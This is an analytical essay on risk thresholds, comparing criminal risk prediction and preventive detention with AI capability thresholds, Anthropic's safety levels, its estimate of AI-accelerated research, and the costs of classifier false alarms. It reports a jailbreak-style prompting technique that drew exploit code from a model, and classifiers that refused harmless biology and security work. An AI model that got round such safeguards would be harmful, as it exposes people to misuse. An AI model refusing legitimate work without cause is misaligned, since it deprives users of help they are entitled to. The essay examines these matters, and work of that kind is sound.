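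An IQ test has a standard error of about 2.5 points. If someone could take it many times without learning from it, about two-thirds of the scores would fall within 2.5 points of the average. A score of 71 is therefore compatible with a true score from about 66 to 76. If nothing else were known about Hall, there would be roughly a one in three chance that his true score was 70 or lower. The Court ruled 5–4 that Florida's rule was unconstitutional. When a score is within the test's margin of error, the state has to let the prisoner present other evidence, such as how well he has coped with everyday life.

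Florida could have raised the cutoff. To catch 95% of people whose true score is exactly 70, it would have needed a cutoff of about 74, which would also have included many people with true scores above 70. The Court instead required judges to look at more evidence when a score was too close to the cutoff to settle the question. This is usually the better solution if more evidence is available and there is time to collect it.

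### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

The cost rule needs a probability of harm, which an AI capability threshold does not provide. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from *risk thresholds*, which limit how likely and how severe a harm may be. A risk threshold might allow a model to raise the probability of a certain amount of economic damage from cybercrime by at most a stated number of percentage points.

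Other industries have such limits. American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those two figures, whether the risk is acceptable depends on what it would take to reduce it further. These industries can estimate such small probabilities partly because they have long records of component failures, which AI developers lack.

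Koessler and colleagues think that risk thresholds are better in principle, because they force someone to state openly how much risk is acceptable. A company that hasn't done this in advance can persuade itself that whatever risk its latest model poses is acceptable. But estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, and a company that must stay under a limit has a reason to produce low ones. They therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds:

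1. Decide how much risk is acceptable, weighing possible harms against benefits and the cost of safeguards.
2. Map the steps by which a model's capabilities could lead to that harm.
3. Find the level of capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit. This becomes the capability threshold.
4. Choose safeguards that would bring the estimated risk back below the limit.

In GovAI's bioterrorism example, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of graduates who could make a virus like influenza increased the estimated yearly chance of an epidemic by 0.85 points. Suppose a regulator would accept a rise of 0.1 points in that chance. If risk grows in proportion to the number of capable people, the capability threshold would be an increase of about 1.2 percentage points in the share of graduates with the skill. An uplift trial would need thousands of participants to detect an effect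 that small.

If GovAI's estimate of the risk were 100 times too high, the threshold would be 118 percentage points, which no model could cross. All the uncertainty in the risk estimate carries over to the capability threshold. But the method lets other people see the assumptions and dispute them. When a developer only announces a capability threshold, nobody else can tell what *R* it used, if any. Koessler and colleagues also argue that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, much as a parole board, rather than the people who designed the VRAG, decides whom to release.

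### Anthropic's decision in May 2025

Anthropic has applied stricter safeguards to a model without establishing that the model had crossed the capability threshold that requires them. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy set safeguards for each AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic could release a model with the lighter ASL-2 safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. It had shown this for every earlier model. With Opus 4, it could not clearly rule out that the model would give people with basic technical training significant help towards a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, so it applied the ASL-3 safeguards. The less capable Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, stayed at ASL-2.

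The ASL-3 safeguards include separate AI systems that screen conversations for dangerous content, rewards for outsiders who find ways around that screening, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. People could still use the model for almost any purpose, which makes a large difference to where the cutoff should be.

In the earlier illustration based on GovAI's estimate, a safeguard that halves the risk would save $2.5 billion a year if the model has the dangerous capability and nothing if it doesn't. If the safeguard costs $100 million, a developer should use it whenever the chance that the model has the capability is above 4%. Developers can seldom be 96% sure that a model near the threshold lacks the capability, so "we can't rule it out" is a reasonable ground for using the safeguard. If the safeguard cost $1 billion, the cutoff would be 40%, and failing to rule out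 the capability would not be enough. A threshold that triggers screening should therefore be much easier to cross than one that stops a release.

### Has AI progress doubled?

In 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether it had crossed its threshold for how much AI is speeding up AI research, and its measurements fell almost exactly on the line. The company's policy had contained a version of this threshold since at least March 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not in researchers' productivity, which can double without doubling the rate of progress.

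Under version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July, Anthropic crosses the threshold if it can "observe or expect" double the normal rate of progress, and if automated research could plausibly account for much of the increase. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would mean achieving two years' progress, an 81-fold gain, in one year. Anthropic compares progress with two rates. One is the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, which nobody can observe once AI is doing much of the work. The other is the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.

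METR (2026), an outside evaluator, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. Among other things, METR found that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating it completely.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the period up to 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled. The public report put the acceleration shown by its leading indicators at "less than a factor of 2".

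The private version was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall figure was above two. METR, which had read the private version, calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". Both descriptions fit 1.97, but readers would draw very different conclusions from them about how close the company was to its threshold.

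The next statements came in Anthropic's filings for its planned public sale of shares. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, warned investors that the company might not notice a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". Zinner compared the successive versions and found that an amendment of 2 November changed this warning to an admission that Anthropic had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until afterwards. Anthropic also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

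Three days later METR published its review of the August report, along with a broader study of the company's progress. In the review, METR wrote that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July. But most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It used Anthropic's version of an index, designed by Epoch AI, that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main result, which is that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that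 AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

The estimate depended on the choice of method more than the interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR thought that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. But if AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research before October 2025, progress in the earlier period was too fast to serve as a baseline without AI, and 1.9 is too low.

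Outsiders can't settle this. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even METR's staff read the findings differently. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

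Anthropic was in much the same position as a Florida court considering an IQ score of 71. If METR's interval is a fair guide to the uncertainty, a company that wanted a 95% chance of detecting a true doubling would have to act on an estimate of about 1.5. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had already reported an estimate of at least 1.5 some weeks earlier, in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Comparing the harm of a miss with the harm of a false alarm also favors acting early. Suppose that "plausible" but less likely than not means a 30% chance. Anthropic should then have acted if a miss was more than 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. It is hard to argue that a miss is less serious than that when the threshold is meant to give early warning of catastrophic risks.

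In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November, Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as past the threshold. The words "or expect" in the policy allowed a decision on this basis. They are justified because a benchmark trend can reveal an acceleration only after the faster research has produced new models, so a company that waits for proof will always act late, as Anthropic admitted it had done before.

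But a threshold based on expectation is harder to check. Anyone with the data can recalculate 1.97, but a forecast depends on the forecaster's judgement. Zinner points out that METR could not publish Anthropic's forecasts for future models because the company had redacted them. Readers of the filing can't tell which models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

Anthropic also wrote that it was still evaluating the implications of having met the threshold. Its policy calls for measures at this point that include detailed logs of all critical AI development, ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. These would be useful whether the acceleration was 1.9 or 2.1, so a false alarm would mainly mean that Anthropic had taken them early.

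Anthropic could also change the threshold, and the August report lists an updated definition among the changes to its policy. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects AI companies to rewrite or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He accepts that companies must sometimes be able to relax their rules, because otherwise they would never dare to make strict ones. But he thinks they should honour a threshold even when they believe a particular crossing shouldn't count. The cost rule supports his view on timing, because a company can revise *R* when it learns something new about the harm, but if it does so only when a model is about to cross the cutoff, the cutoff no longer constrains the company.

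## Who bears the cost of false alarms?

In violence risk assessment, a false alarm mainly harms the person wrongly flagged, who may lose years of freedom. When a developer or a government restricts an AI model that would have caused no harm, the developer and the model's users bear the loss. Each user usually loses far less than a prisoner does, but there may be millions of users.

### The number needed to detain

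The *number needed to detain* is how many flagged people a state would have to lock up to stop one of them from being violent. It equals 1 / PPV, so if half of the people a tool flags would be violent, the number is two, and one of those two would not have been violent.

British ministers proposed detaining people they considered dangerous because of a severe personality disorder, including, as Watts (1999) reported in *Presumed dangerous*, some with no criminal convictions. In *Detention of people with dangerous severe personality disorders*, Buchanan and Leese (2001) used 21 studies to work out the sensitivity and specificity of predictions of violence in the community, then applied these rates to the supposed base rate of violence among the people the plan targeted. They calculated that the state would have had to detain six people to prevent one violent act. Predicting over shorter periods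 did not improve accuracy.

The 2012 review by Fazel and colleagues found a median number needed to detain of two. That number depends heavily on the base rate, so the result does not show that the tools had become three times as good. With the review's sensitivity of 92% and specificity of 36%, the number needed to detain is 2.4 in a group where a third of people will be violent, about six where 12% will be, and about 18 where 4% will be.

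The number needed to detain also depends on the cutoff. For an instrument with an AUC of 0.70, in a group where 24% will be violent, a cutoff that catches 84% of future offenders gives a number needed to detain of just over three. Raising the cutoff until it catches only 12% of them brings the number below two. A government can therefore make its detention policy look more efficient by raising the cutoff, even though the policy would then miss most of the people it is meant to stop.

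Buchanan and Leese expected the number to be higher than six in practice, because assessors would use the tools on people unlike those in the validation studies and would sometimes lack information they needed. The number also leaves out how long detention lasts. People in the 2012 review were followed for just over four years on average. Detaining 2.4 people for that long comes to about ten years, of which people who would have harmed nobody would serve about six.

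Taxpayers share the cost. According to *Forensic psychiatry and public protection*, a bed in a medium-security hospital costs four times as much per year as a prison place, and a high-security bed costs six times as much.

### Indeterminate sentences in England and Wales

From 2005, courts in England and Wales could give people convicted of certain violent and sexual offences a sentence of Imprisonment for Public Protection (IPP). The judge set a minimum term, called the tariff. After that, the person stayed in prison until the Parole Board was satisfied that the public no longer needed protection from them. The Howard League's *Terminating your IPP licence* (2026), a guide from a prison reform charity, puts the total at 8,711 sentences, including those given under a parallel version for children. Parliament abolished the sentence in 2012, but only for new cases.

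There were 5,040 IPP prisoners in June 2015, according to the criminal justice writer Russell Webster. By March 2026 there were 2,329, according to the Justice Committee's *Correspondence from Lord Timpson, Minister for Prisons, Probation and Reducing Reoffending* (2026). Of these, 896 had never been released and 1,433 had gone back to prison after release. The figure in Shead (2026), *More than 800 prisoners still serving indefinite IPP sentences*, probably covers only those who had never been released.

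In September 2025, about a quarter of the prisoners who had never been released (233 people) were at least 15 years past their tariffs, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Prison Sentences* (2025).

Nobody knows how many of the 233 would have been violent. If the 41% PPV from the 2012 review applied to them, about 137 would have harmed nobody and would together have spent more than 2,000 extra years in prison. The real number of false alarms could be lower, because the Parole Board has had many chances to release the least dangerous prisoners, or higher, because long imprisonment makes it harder for a prisoner to show that he can live safely outside.

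Rozenberg (2026), in *Flaw in the IPP system*, reports that Niki Haycock spent nearly 18 years longer in prison than he could have expected under a correct sentence. A court gave him an IPP sentence in 2006 for offences that the law did not cover, and the Court of Appeal freed him in August 2026. The mistake was a legal error, not a faulty prediction, but a harmless man whom the Parole Board wrongly considers dangerous also spends extra time in prison.

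The burden continues after release, because people on licence can be recalled to prison if they break its conditions. There were 426 such recalls in 2025, down from 619 in 2024.

Ministers now accept that the sentence was wrong. In Hansard's *Imprisonment for Public Protection Prisoners* (2026), the prisons minister calls it "a stain on our justice system". BriefTea's *Burnham to end indefinite jail terms by parliament's end* reports that on 30 August 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the government would legislate to end the remaining sentences before the next election, which would be at least 14 years after the sentence was abolished.

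The United States has a comparable system for sex offenders, called civil commitment. About 20 states and the federal government can hold people in secure facilities after their prison sentences end if a court finds them likely to offend again. Several thousand people are held this way. The Supreme Court upheld this in *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), reasoning that commitment is not a punishment. Commitment usually has no fixed end, so a person who would never have reoffended has to convince others of that before he can leave, as an IPP prisoner does.

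### The case for and against preventive detention

A prisoner who has served his tariff has received the punishment the court thought his crime deserved. Critics object that any further time is for something he has not done and may never do. He also can't defend himself as he could at a trial, because much of the evidence against him is about what other people with similar histories did. In July 2026, United Nations experts accused Britain of "perpetuating serious human rights violations" through imprisonment for public protection (IPP), according to the Morning Star's *UN urges British government to 'eradicate the stain' of preventative detentions*.

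Some critics object mainly to the number of mistakes, and a more accurate tool would partly answer their objection. Others hold that people can always choose not to offend, and that the state should treat them as capable of that choice until they offend. For these critics, even a tool with a PPV of 95% would not justify detention.

Defenders of preventive detention reply that the victims of a miss are innocent too, and never agreed to the risk of a release. States already restrict harmless people to protect others, for example by quarantining everyone exposed to a dangerous infection even though most of them are healthy. A man convicted of a serious assault arguably has a weaker complaint than a quarantined traveller, because his own conduct gave the state a reason to worry. Paul Boateng, a minister at the time of the 1999 proposals, accepted that the proposals raised "challenging questions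 of human rights" (Boateng, in *Managing dangerous people with severe personality disorder*), but argued for a system that met the need for protection.

The quarantine argument may justify a few weeks' detention in decent conditions, but it gives much less support to the IPP sentence. Quarantine normally ends on a fixed date, and the traveller doesn't have to persuade a board that he is healthy.

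### What a false alarm costs with an AI model

A developer can make two kinds of false alarm. It can conclude that a model has a dangerous capability when it doesn't, in which case the safeguards are unnecessary for everyone. Or the model can have the capability, but the safeguards can block someone with a harmless purpose. Most of the published evidence is about blocked requests.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that it had deliberately made the safeguards too broad to release the model sooner.

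That 5% counts every flagged session, whether or not the user meant harm. Nearly all users are lawful, so nearly all flags are probably false alarms. At a 5% flag rate, if one session in 10,000 were malicious and the classifiers caught every one, only one flagged session in 500 would be malicious.

The burden also falls unevenly, which the average doesn't show. A novelist might never see a flag, but a biologist would see them constantly, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, a report from the technology site The Register, quotes the immunologist Derya Unutmaz complaining that the model treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Another user couldn't get help editing a CV for a job in application security.

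Users had made similar complaints about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* counts more than 30 in April 2026, some about structural biology and cybersecurity teaching materials. These complaints show what kinds of work the safeguards interrupt, but not how often, since most people blocked by a classifier don't report it.

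Biology is difficult for classifiers because harmless and dangerous projects can involve the same steps. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Someone who wants to build a weapon can also split the project into dozens of innocent-looking questions, as Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* points out.

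On 7 August, Anthropic announced that retraining the biology classifier had cut these interventions by about 85%. It had checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests. Most of the earlier false alarms therefore seem to have come from a crude classifier rather than an unavoidable trade-off between safety and access. The improvement mainly helped students and people with everyday medical questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

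The next version, Fable 5.1, reduced cybersecurity interventions per session in Anthropic's coding tool by about 60%, partly because it allowed users to search for software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them (Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*). Both figures are relative. Anthropic has not said what share of harmless biology or security requests its classifiers block, and an outsider would need that share to estimate how much false alarms burden users.

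Fable 5's restrictions on work to develop rival frontier models were hidden at first, so a researcher could get a worse answer without knowing why. Hidden false alarms are particularly hard to correct, because the people they affect don't know to complain. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic made the restrictions visible after a backlash and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff", while warning that users might see more false positives for a time.

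Developers reduce the burden on specialists through *trusted access*, giving a less restricted model to people who pass vetting. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, went first to a small group of cybersecurity organisations. But vetting takes time and favours well-known institutions. *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's forum, argues that academics outside major research centres get blanket refusals, and that this is especially hard on scientists in countries such as Brazil. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to organisations in the United States.

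These scientists could lose a lot. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 made parts of its drug design work about ten times as fast, and that nine of 14 protein targets yielded strong candidates. Anthropic is describing its own product, and a promising protein is a long way from a medicine. Still, a slower search for treatments harms future patients, who will never know that a classifier caused the delay. *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a researcher's account of having legitimate work blocked, also raises the possibility that safeguards against biological harm could hold back the research that prevents it.

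Safeguards also use computing power. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newest monitoring system checks every token, or piece of text, that a model processes, and adds about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI pays this whether or not the model ever does anything dangerous. If only one developer pays for such monitoring, its competitors can offer cheaper or faster models.

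### The June 2026 withdrawal

A much broader restriction came three days after Fable 5's release. On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government export control order barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its older models stayed available.

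The government cited national security. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that officials feared hostile actors could get around the models' safeguards, or "jailbreak" them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that made it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

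Anthropic disagreed with the order from the start. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the technique narrow and argues that it did not justify recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The company later found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

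On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so users still carried part of the burden after the order ended.

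It is unclear whether the order was a false alarm. Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the Amazon researchers had not drawn out any ability unique to Fable 5. They are weaker evidence about what else someone could have done with the same flaw, because Fable 5 had far stronger hacking abilities behind its safeguards than Haiku 4.5 has. Anthropic also had a strong commercial interest in showing that the order was a mistake, and the government's letter gave no details that outsiders could check.

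The restoration doesn't settle the question either. The government might have lifted the controls because it had overreacted, or because the new classifier fixed a real problem. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), which fits both explanations.

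The government also asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6 Sol that month. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily offered the model only to customers the government had approved. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* summarises a common reaction to the episode, that American developers would become more cautious and Chinese developers would overtake them. A 19-day withdrawal is unlikely to cause that by itself, but customers may hesitate to build a business on a model that could be withdrawn suddenly.

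### Are false alarms about AI cheap enough to justify lower cutoffs?

An AI model has no settled claim to liberty. No court treats switching one off as imprisonment, though some philosophers think that future systems might have interests of their own. Developers can also restrict a model by degrees, for example by sending one kind of request to a weaker model, monitoring use more closely or limiting access to vetted users. They can relax a restriction that proves too strict, whereas the Court of Appeal couldn't give Haycock back his 18 years. Anthropic relaxed one within two months for most everyday biology questions.

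These differences are a good argument for a lower cutoff. Under the cost rule, the less harm a false alarm does compared with a miss, the lower the probability at which a developer should act. Anthropic reasoned this way when it blocked almost all biology questions. It expected many false alarms but judged that misuse could be catastrophic.

Counting only what each user loses weakens the argument, because small losses add up across many users. In the earlier illustration based on GovAI's estimate, a developer should use a safeguard costing $100 million a year if there was more than a 4% chance that the model had the dangerous capability. A restriction that cost 100 million users a dollar each would reach that total. At ten dollars each, the total would be $1 billion and the cutoff would rise to 40%. No single user would have much reason to complain in either case, so a developer or regulator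 could easily overlook the difference.

Lifting a restriction does not undo all of its effects. A patient who needed a treatment during the delay doesn't benefit when it arrives later. Users who have switched to another company's model may stay there, and if that model has weaker safeguards, the restriction may have increased the risk of misuse. Restrictions can also last longer than anyone intended. Parliament found it much easier to stop new IPP sentences than to release the people already serving them. Professional biologists were still waiting for general access to Fable's full abilities in September, three months after its launch.

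On balance, the differences justify lower cutoffs for narrow measures, such as monitoring or sending some requests to a weaker model, if the developer measures how many harmless requests it blocks and keeps reducing that number. They are a much weaker reason to withdraw a model from everyone, because withdrawal does the most total harm and most of the people it harms were never under suspicion.

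## Once a threshold has been acted on, how can anyone tell whether it was right?

Often nobody can tell, because acting on a threshold removes the evidence that would test it. If a parole board keeps a man in prison, it never learns whether he would have committed a violent offence outside. Similarly, if a developer puts strong safeguards around an AI model and nothing bad happens, the safeguards may have prevented harm, or the model may never have been dangerous.

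### How detention distorts measured accuracy

In the earlier example of 100 prisoners who all went free, the instrument flagged 30, of whom 14 became violent. Suppose the board instead detains 20 of the 30 and releases only the ten it considers safest, two of whom become violent. A researcher who follows up the 80 people released gets a very different picture of the same instrument:

| | Everyone goes free | The board detains 20 of the 30 flagged |
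|---|---|---|
| Flagged and later violent | 14 | 2 |
| Flagged but harmless | 16 | 8 |
| Cleared but later violent | 6 | 6 |
| Cleared and harmless | 64 | 64 |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 25% |
| Specificity | 80% | 89% |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.57 |

The instrument now looks little better than guessing, and it looks worse the better the board is at choosing the safest flagged prisoners to release. The negative predictive value stays at 91% because the board released everyone the instrument did not flag.

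The researcher could add the 20 detainees back in, but would have to guess how many would have been violent if released. The positive predictive value is 7% if none of them would have been and 73% if all of them would have been. A prison service that counts every detainee as a crime prevented is assuming that all 20 would have been violent.

Supervision and treatment can distort the figures in the same direction. If either keeps a flagged man from committing violence, he counts as a false alarm.

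Researchers can fairly test a prediction of danger only if some of the people flagged as dangerous go free anyway. Parole boards rarely allow this, but a court in New York once did, and prosecutors in Washington State have allowed it many times.

### The Baxstrom patients

Johnnie Baxstrom went to prison in New York for assault in 1958 and was later transferred to Dannemora, a prison service hospital for mentally ill convicts. When his maximum sentence ended in 1961, psychiatrists judged him too dangerous for an ordinary mental hospital, so he stayed. In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), the US Supreme Court ruled that the state had denied him equal protection of the law, because other people facing commitment could ask a jury to decide whether they were dangerously mentally ill.

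The state then had to move 967 patients from Dannemora and a similar hospital to 18 civil hospitals, whose staff dreaded their arrival. Steadman describes the next four years or so in *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience*. Only 26 of the 967 went back to a hospital for the "criminally insane". In a sample of 246 whose records he studied closely, 20% had some record of assault, mostly inside the civil hospitals. Those hospitals released 121 of the sample into the community, for an average of about two and a half years. Police arrested 21 of them (17%), and courts convicted nine (7%) of an offence.

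The psychiatrists had been partly right. In the two years before the ruling, they had approved 359 other patients for transfer, and only 6% of those had a record of assault afterwards. The patients they had held back were therefore more dangerous, as predicted, but far less so than the predictions implied. In risk assessment terms, the psychiatrists' discrimination was better than their calibration. Some of the difference between the two groups was probably due to age, since the approved men were about ten years older.

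The 17% arrest rate is a poor measure of violence. Some of the arrests were for offences such as public drunkenness, and some violence led to no arrest. Among 98 of the released patients, 14 committed a violent act that appears in police or hospital records. Police arrested seven of the 14, and the other seven went back to hospital. Counting only arrests for violence would have missed half of these violent patients, and even the fuller count leaves out assaults that nobody reported.

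Because these patients were released, researchers could also see how well a simple rule would have worked. Flagging everyone under 50 with a serious criminal history would have picked out 11 of the 14 violent patients and 25 who were not violent.

The results may not apply to younger offenders. The transferred patients were 47 on average and had spent an average of 14 years in hospitals for the criminally insane. Half of them were still in civil hospitals when the follow-up ended, so the results show more about moving patients to lower security than about releasing them.

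### Sex offenders whom Washington released

In 1990, Washington State passed the first American law for detaining "sexually violent predators" after their sentences. A state committee reviews sex offenders nearing release and refers those who seem to meet the legal criteria to prosecutors, who decide whether to ask a court to commit them. Milloy (2003), in *Six-Year Follow-Up of Released Sex Offenders Recommended for Commitment*, counted 3,134 reviews and 145 referrals in the first six years. Prosecutors declined 97 of the referrals because they could not prove one or more of the law's requirements. The state therefore released dozens of people its committee had thought dangerous enough to detain.

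Milloy followed 89 of them for six years, and 26 (29%) were convicted of a new felony sex offence. The Washington State Institute for Public Policy's *Six-Year Follow-Up of 135 Released Sex Offenders Recommended for Commitment* (2007) added 46 more people and found that 31 of the 135 (23%) had such a conviction. Among all 4,091 sex offenders whom the state released or finished supervising between 1994 and 1998, the rate was 2.7% in five years. The people referred for commitment were therefore reconvicted at roughly eight times the usual rate, but more than three-quarters had no new conviction for a felony sex offence. At 23%, the state would have had to detain between four and five people for six years to prevent one of them from being convicted of such an offence.

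Convictions undercount sexual violence too. Seventeen people in the larger group had convictions for other violent felonies, and police had originally arrested six of them for felony sex offences. Counting those arrests raises the total from 31 people to 36, or 27%. Many victims of sexual offences never go to the police. Some people in the group also spent part of the six years in prison for other crimes, which gave them less opportunity to reoffend.

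The law allows commitment only of people "likely" to commit further predatory sexual violence, so the true rate would have to be much higher than 23% for the average person in this group to qualify. If "likely" means a probability above 50%, more than half of those who reoffended would need to have escaped conviction. That is possible, but nobody can establish it from conviction records.

Prosecutors also chose whom to pursue, so the follow-up doesn't show what the committed offenders would have done. If prosecutors dropped the cases with the weakest evidence of danger, the people they took to court were probably more dangerous than the ones they let go, but the two groups may have been similar if cases were dropped for another reason, such as a doubtful diagnosis. The rate seems to have fallen over time. The figures imply that only five of the 46 people added in 2007, or 11%, had a new felony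 sex conviction, perhaps because the later referrals were less dangerous.

### Does using an instrument reduce violence?

Hospitals want an instrument mainly to prevent violence, so another way to judge one is to introduce it in some places and not others and count the violent incidents in each.

*Structured risk assessment and violence in acute psychiatric wards* (Abderhalden, Needham and colleagues, 2008) reports the most encouraging trial, which took place on 14 psychiatric admission wards. Nurses on some wards scored new patients for risk, and whenever a patient scored high, staff had to consider how to prevent violence. Severe aggressive incidents fell by 41% relative to the other wards, and the use of coercion fell by 27%.

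Better prediction may not explain all of that improvement. Ramesh and colleagues estimated that checklists of this kind flag 59% of the patients who become violent. At that sensitivity, staff would have had to prevent about 70% of the violence among flagged patients to cut the total by 41%. If the checklist's true sensitivity was 83%, the top of the estimated range, they would still have had to prevent about half. Some of the benefit could have come from nurses paying closer attention to every patient.

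Other attempts have gone less well. In a Dutch trial that Troquete and colleagues published in 2013, some case managers at outpatient forensic clinics assessed their clients with a structured tool and planned care with them, while others worked as usual. The share of clients with a violent or criminal incident did not differ significantly between the two groups. About a third of the clients who should have been assessed never were, so the trial is better evidence about introducing a tool in a busy clinic than about the tool's accuracy.

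*Monitoring risk assessment on an acute psychiatric ward* (Florisse and Delespaul, 2020) compared the 26 weeks before a ward started using a risk assessment instrument with the 26 weeks after. Aggression did not fall, and the time patients spent in seclusion rose by more than ten hours on average. Nurses felt more stressed and did more paperwork. The study covered one ward and had no comparison group, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the results, but they show how a score could lead staff to keep patients in seclusion for longer without making anyone safer.

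*Do Risk Assessment Tools Help Manage and Reduce Risk of Violence*, by Viljoen, Cochrane and Jonnson, reviewed 73 studies covering 31,551 patients and offenders. It found too little evidence to conclude that the tools directly reduce violence or reoffending. Staff often didn't follow the tools or use them to plan treatment, and many of the problems that assessments identified went untreated. Results were better where agencies trained their staff and told them what to do about each level of risk. The review also quotes a 2010 warning by Hilton and two of the VRAG's designers, Rice and Harris, that nobody could promise introducing a formal risk assessment would improve real decisions.

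These trials test the action that follows a score as much as the score. Suppose an instrument flags 80% of the patients who will be violent, staff act on 60% of its flags, and acting prevents half of the violence those patients would have committed. Violence then falls by 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 24%. If staff act on only a quarter of the flags, it falls by 10%, which a small trial would probably miss, even though the instrument is just as accurate.

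Researchers could separate the effect of the scores from the effect of the preventive steps by adding a third group of wards, where staff take the same steps with patients chosen at random. If violence fell as much there as on the wards that used scores, the preventive steps would explain the drop.

### What could count as outcome evidence for AI?

The nearest equivalent to the Baxstrom patients is an *open-weight* model, whose developer publishes its weights so that anyone can run it and remove its safeguards. If an open-weight model gets the same scores as a restricted one, evaluators can look at what people do with it. The UK's AI Security Institute has compared scores for the two kinds of model on long simulated cyberattacks, in a chart that OpenAI (2026) reproduced in July. Evaluators would also need records of real attacks and of the models the attackers used.

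The comparison is harder to interpret if an open-weight model reaches a given score months after the leading closed models, because defenders may have used those months to find and fix the flaws it could exploit. If little harm occurs in the year after its release, restricting the closed models might look unnecessary even though it may have given defenders the time they needed. Misuse is also hard to count, because someone who runs a model on their own computers leaves no record with its developer. Nobody can take the weights back if the model turns out to be dangerous, so it would be reckless to release one just to create a comparison group.

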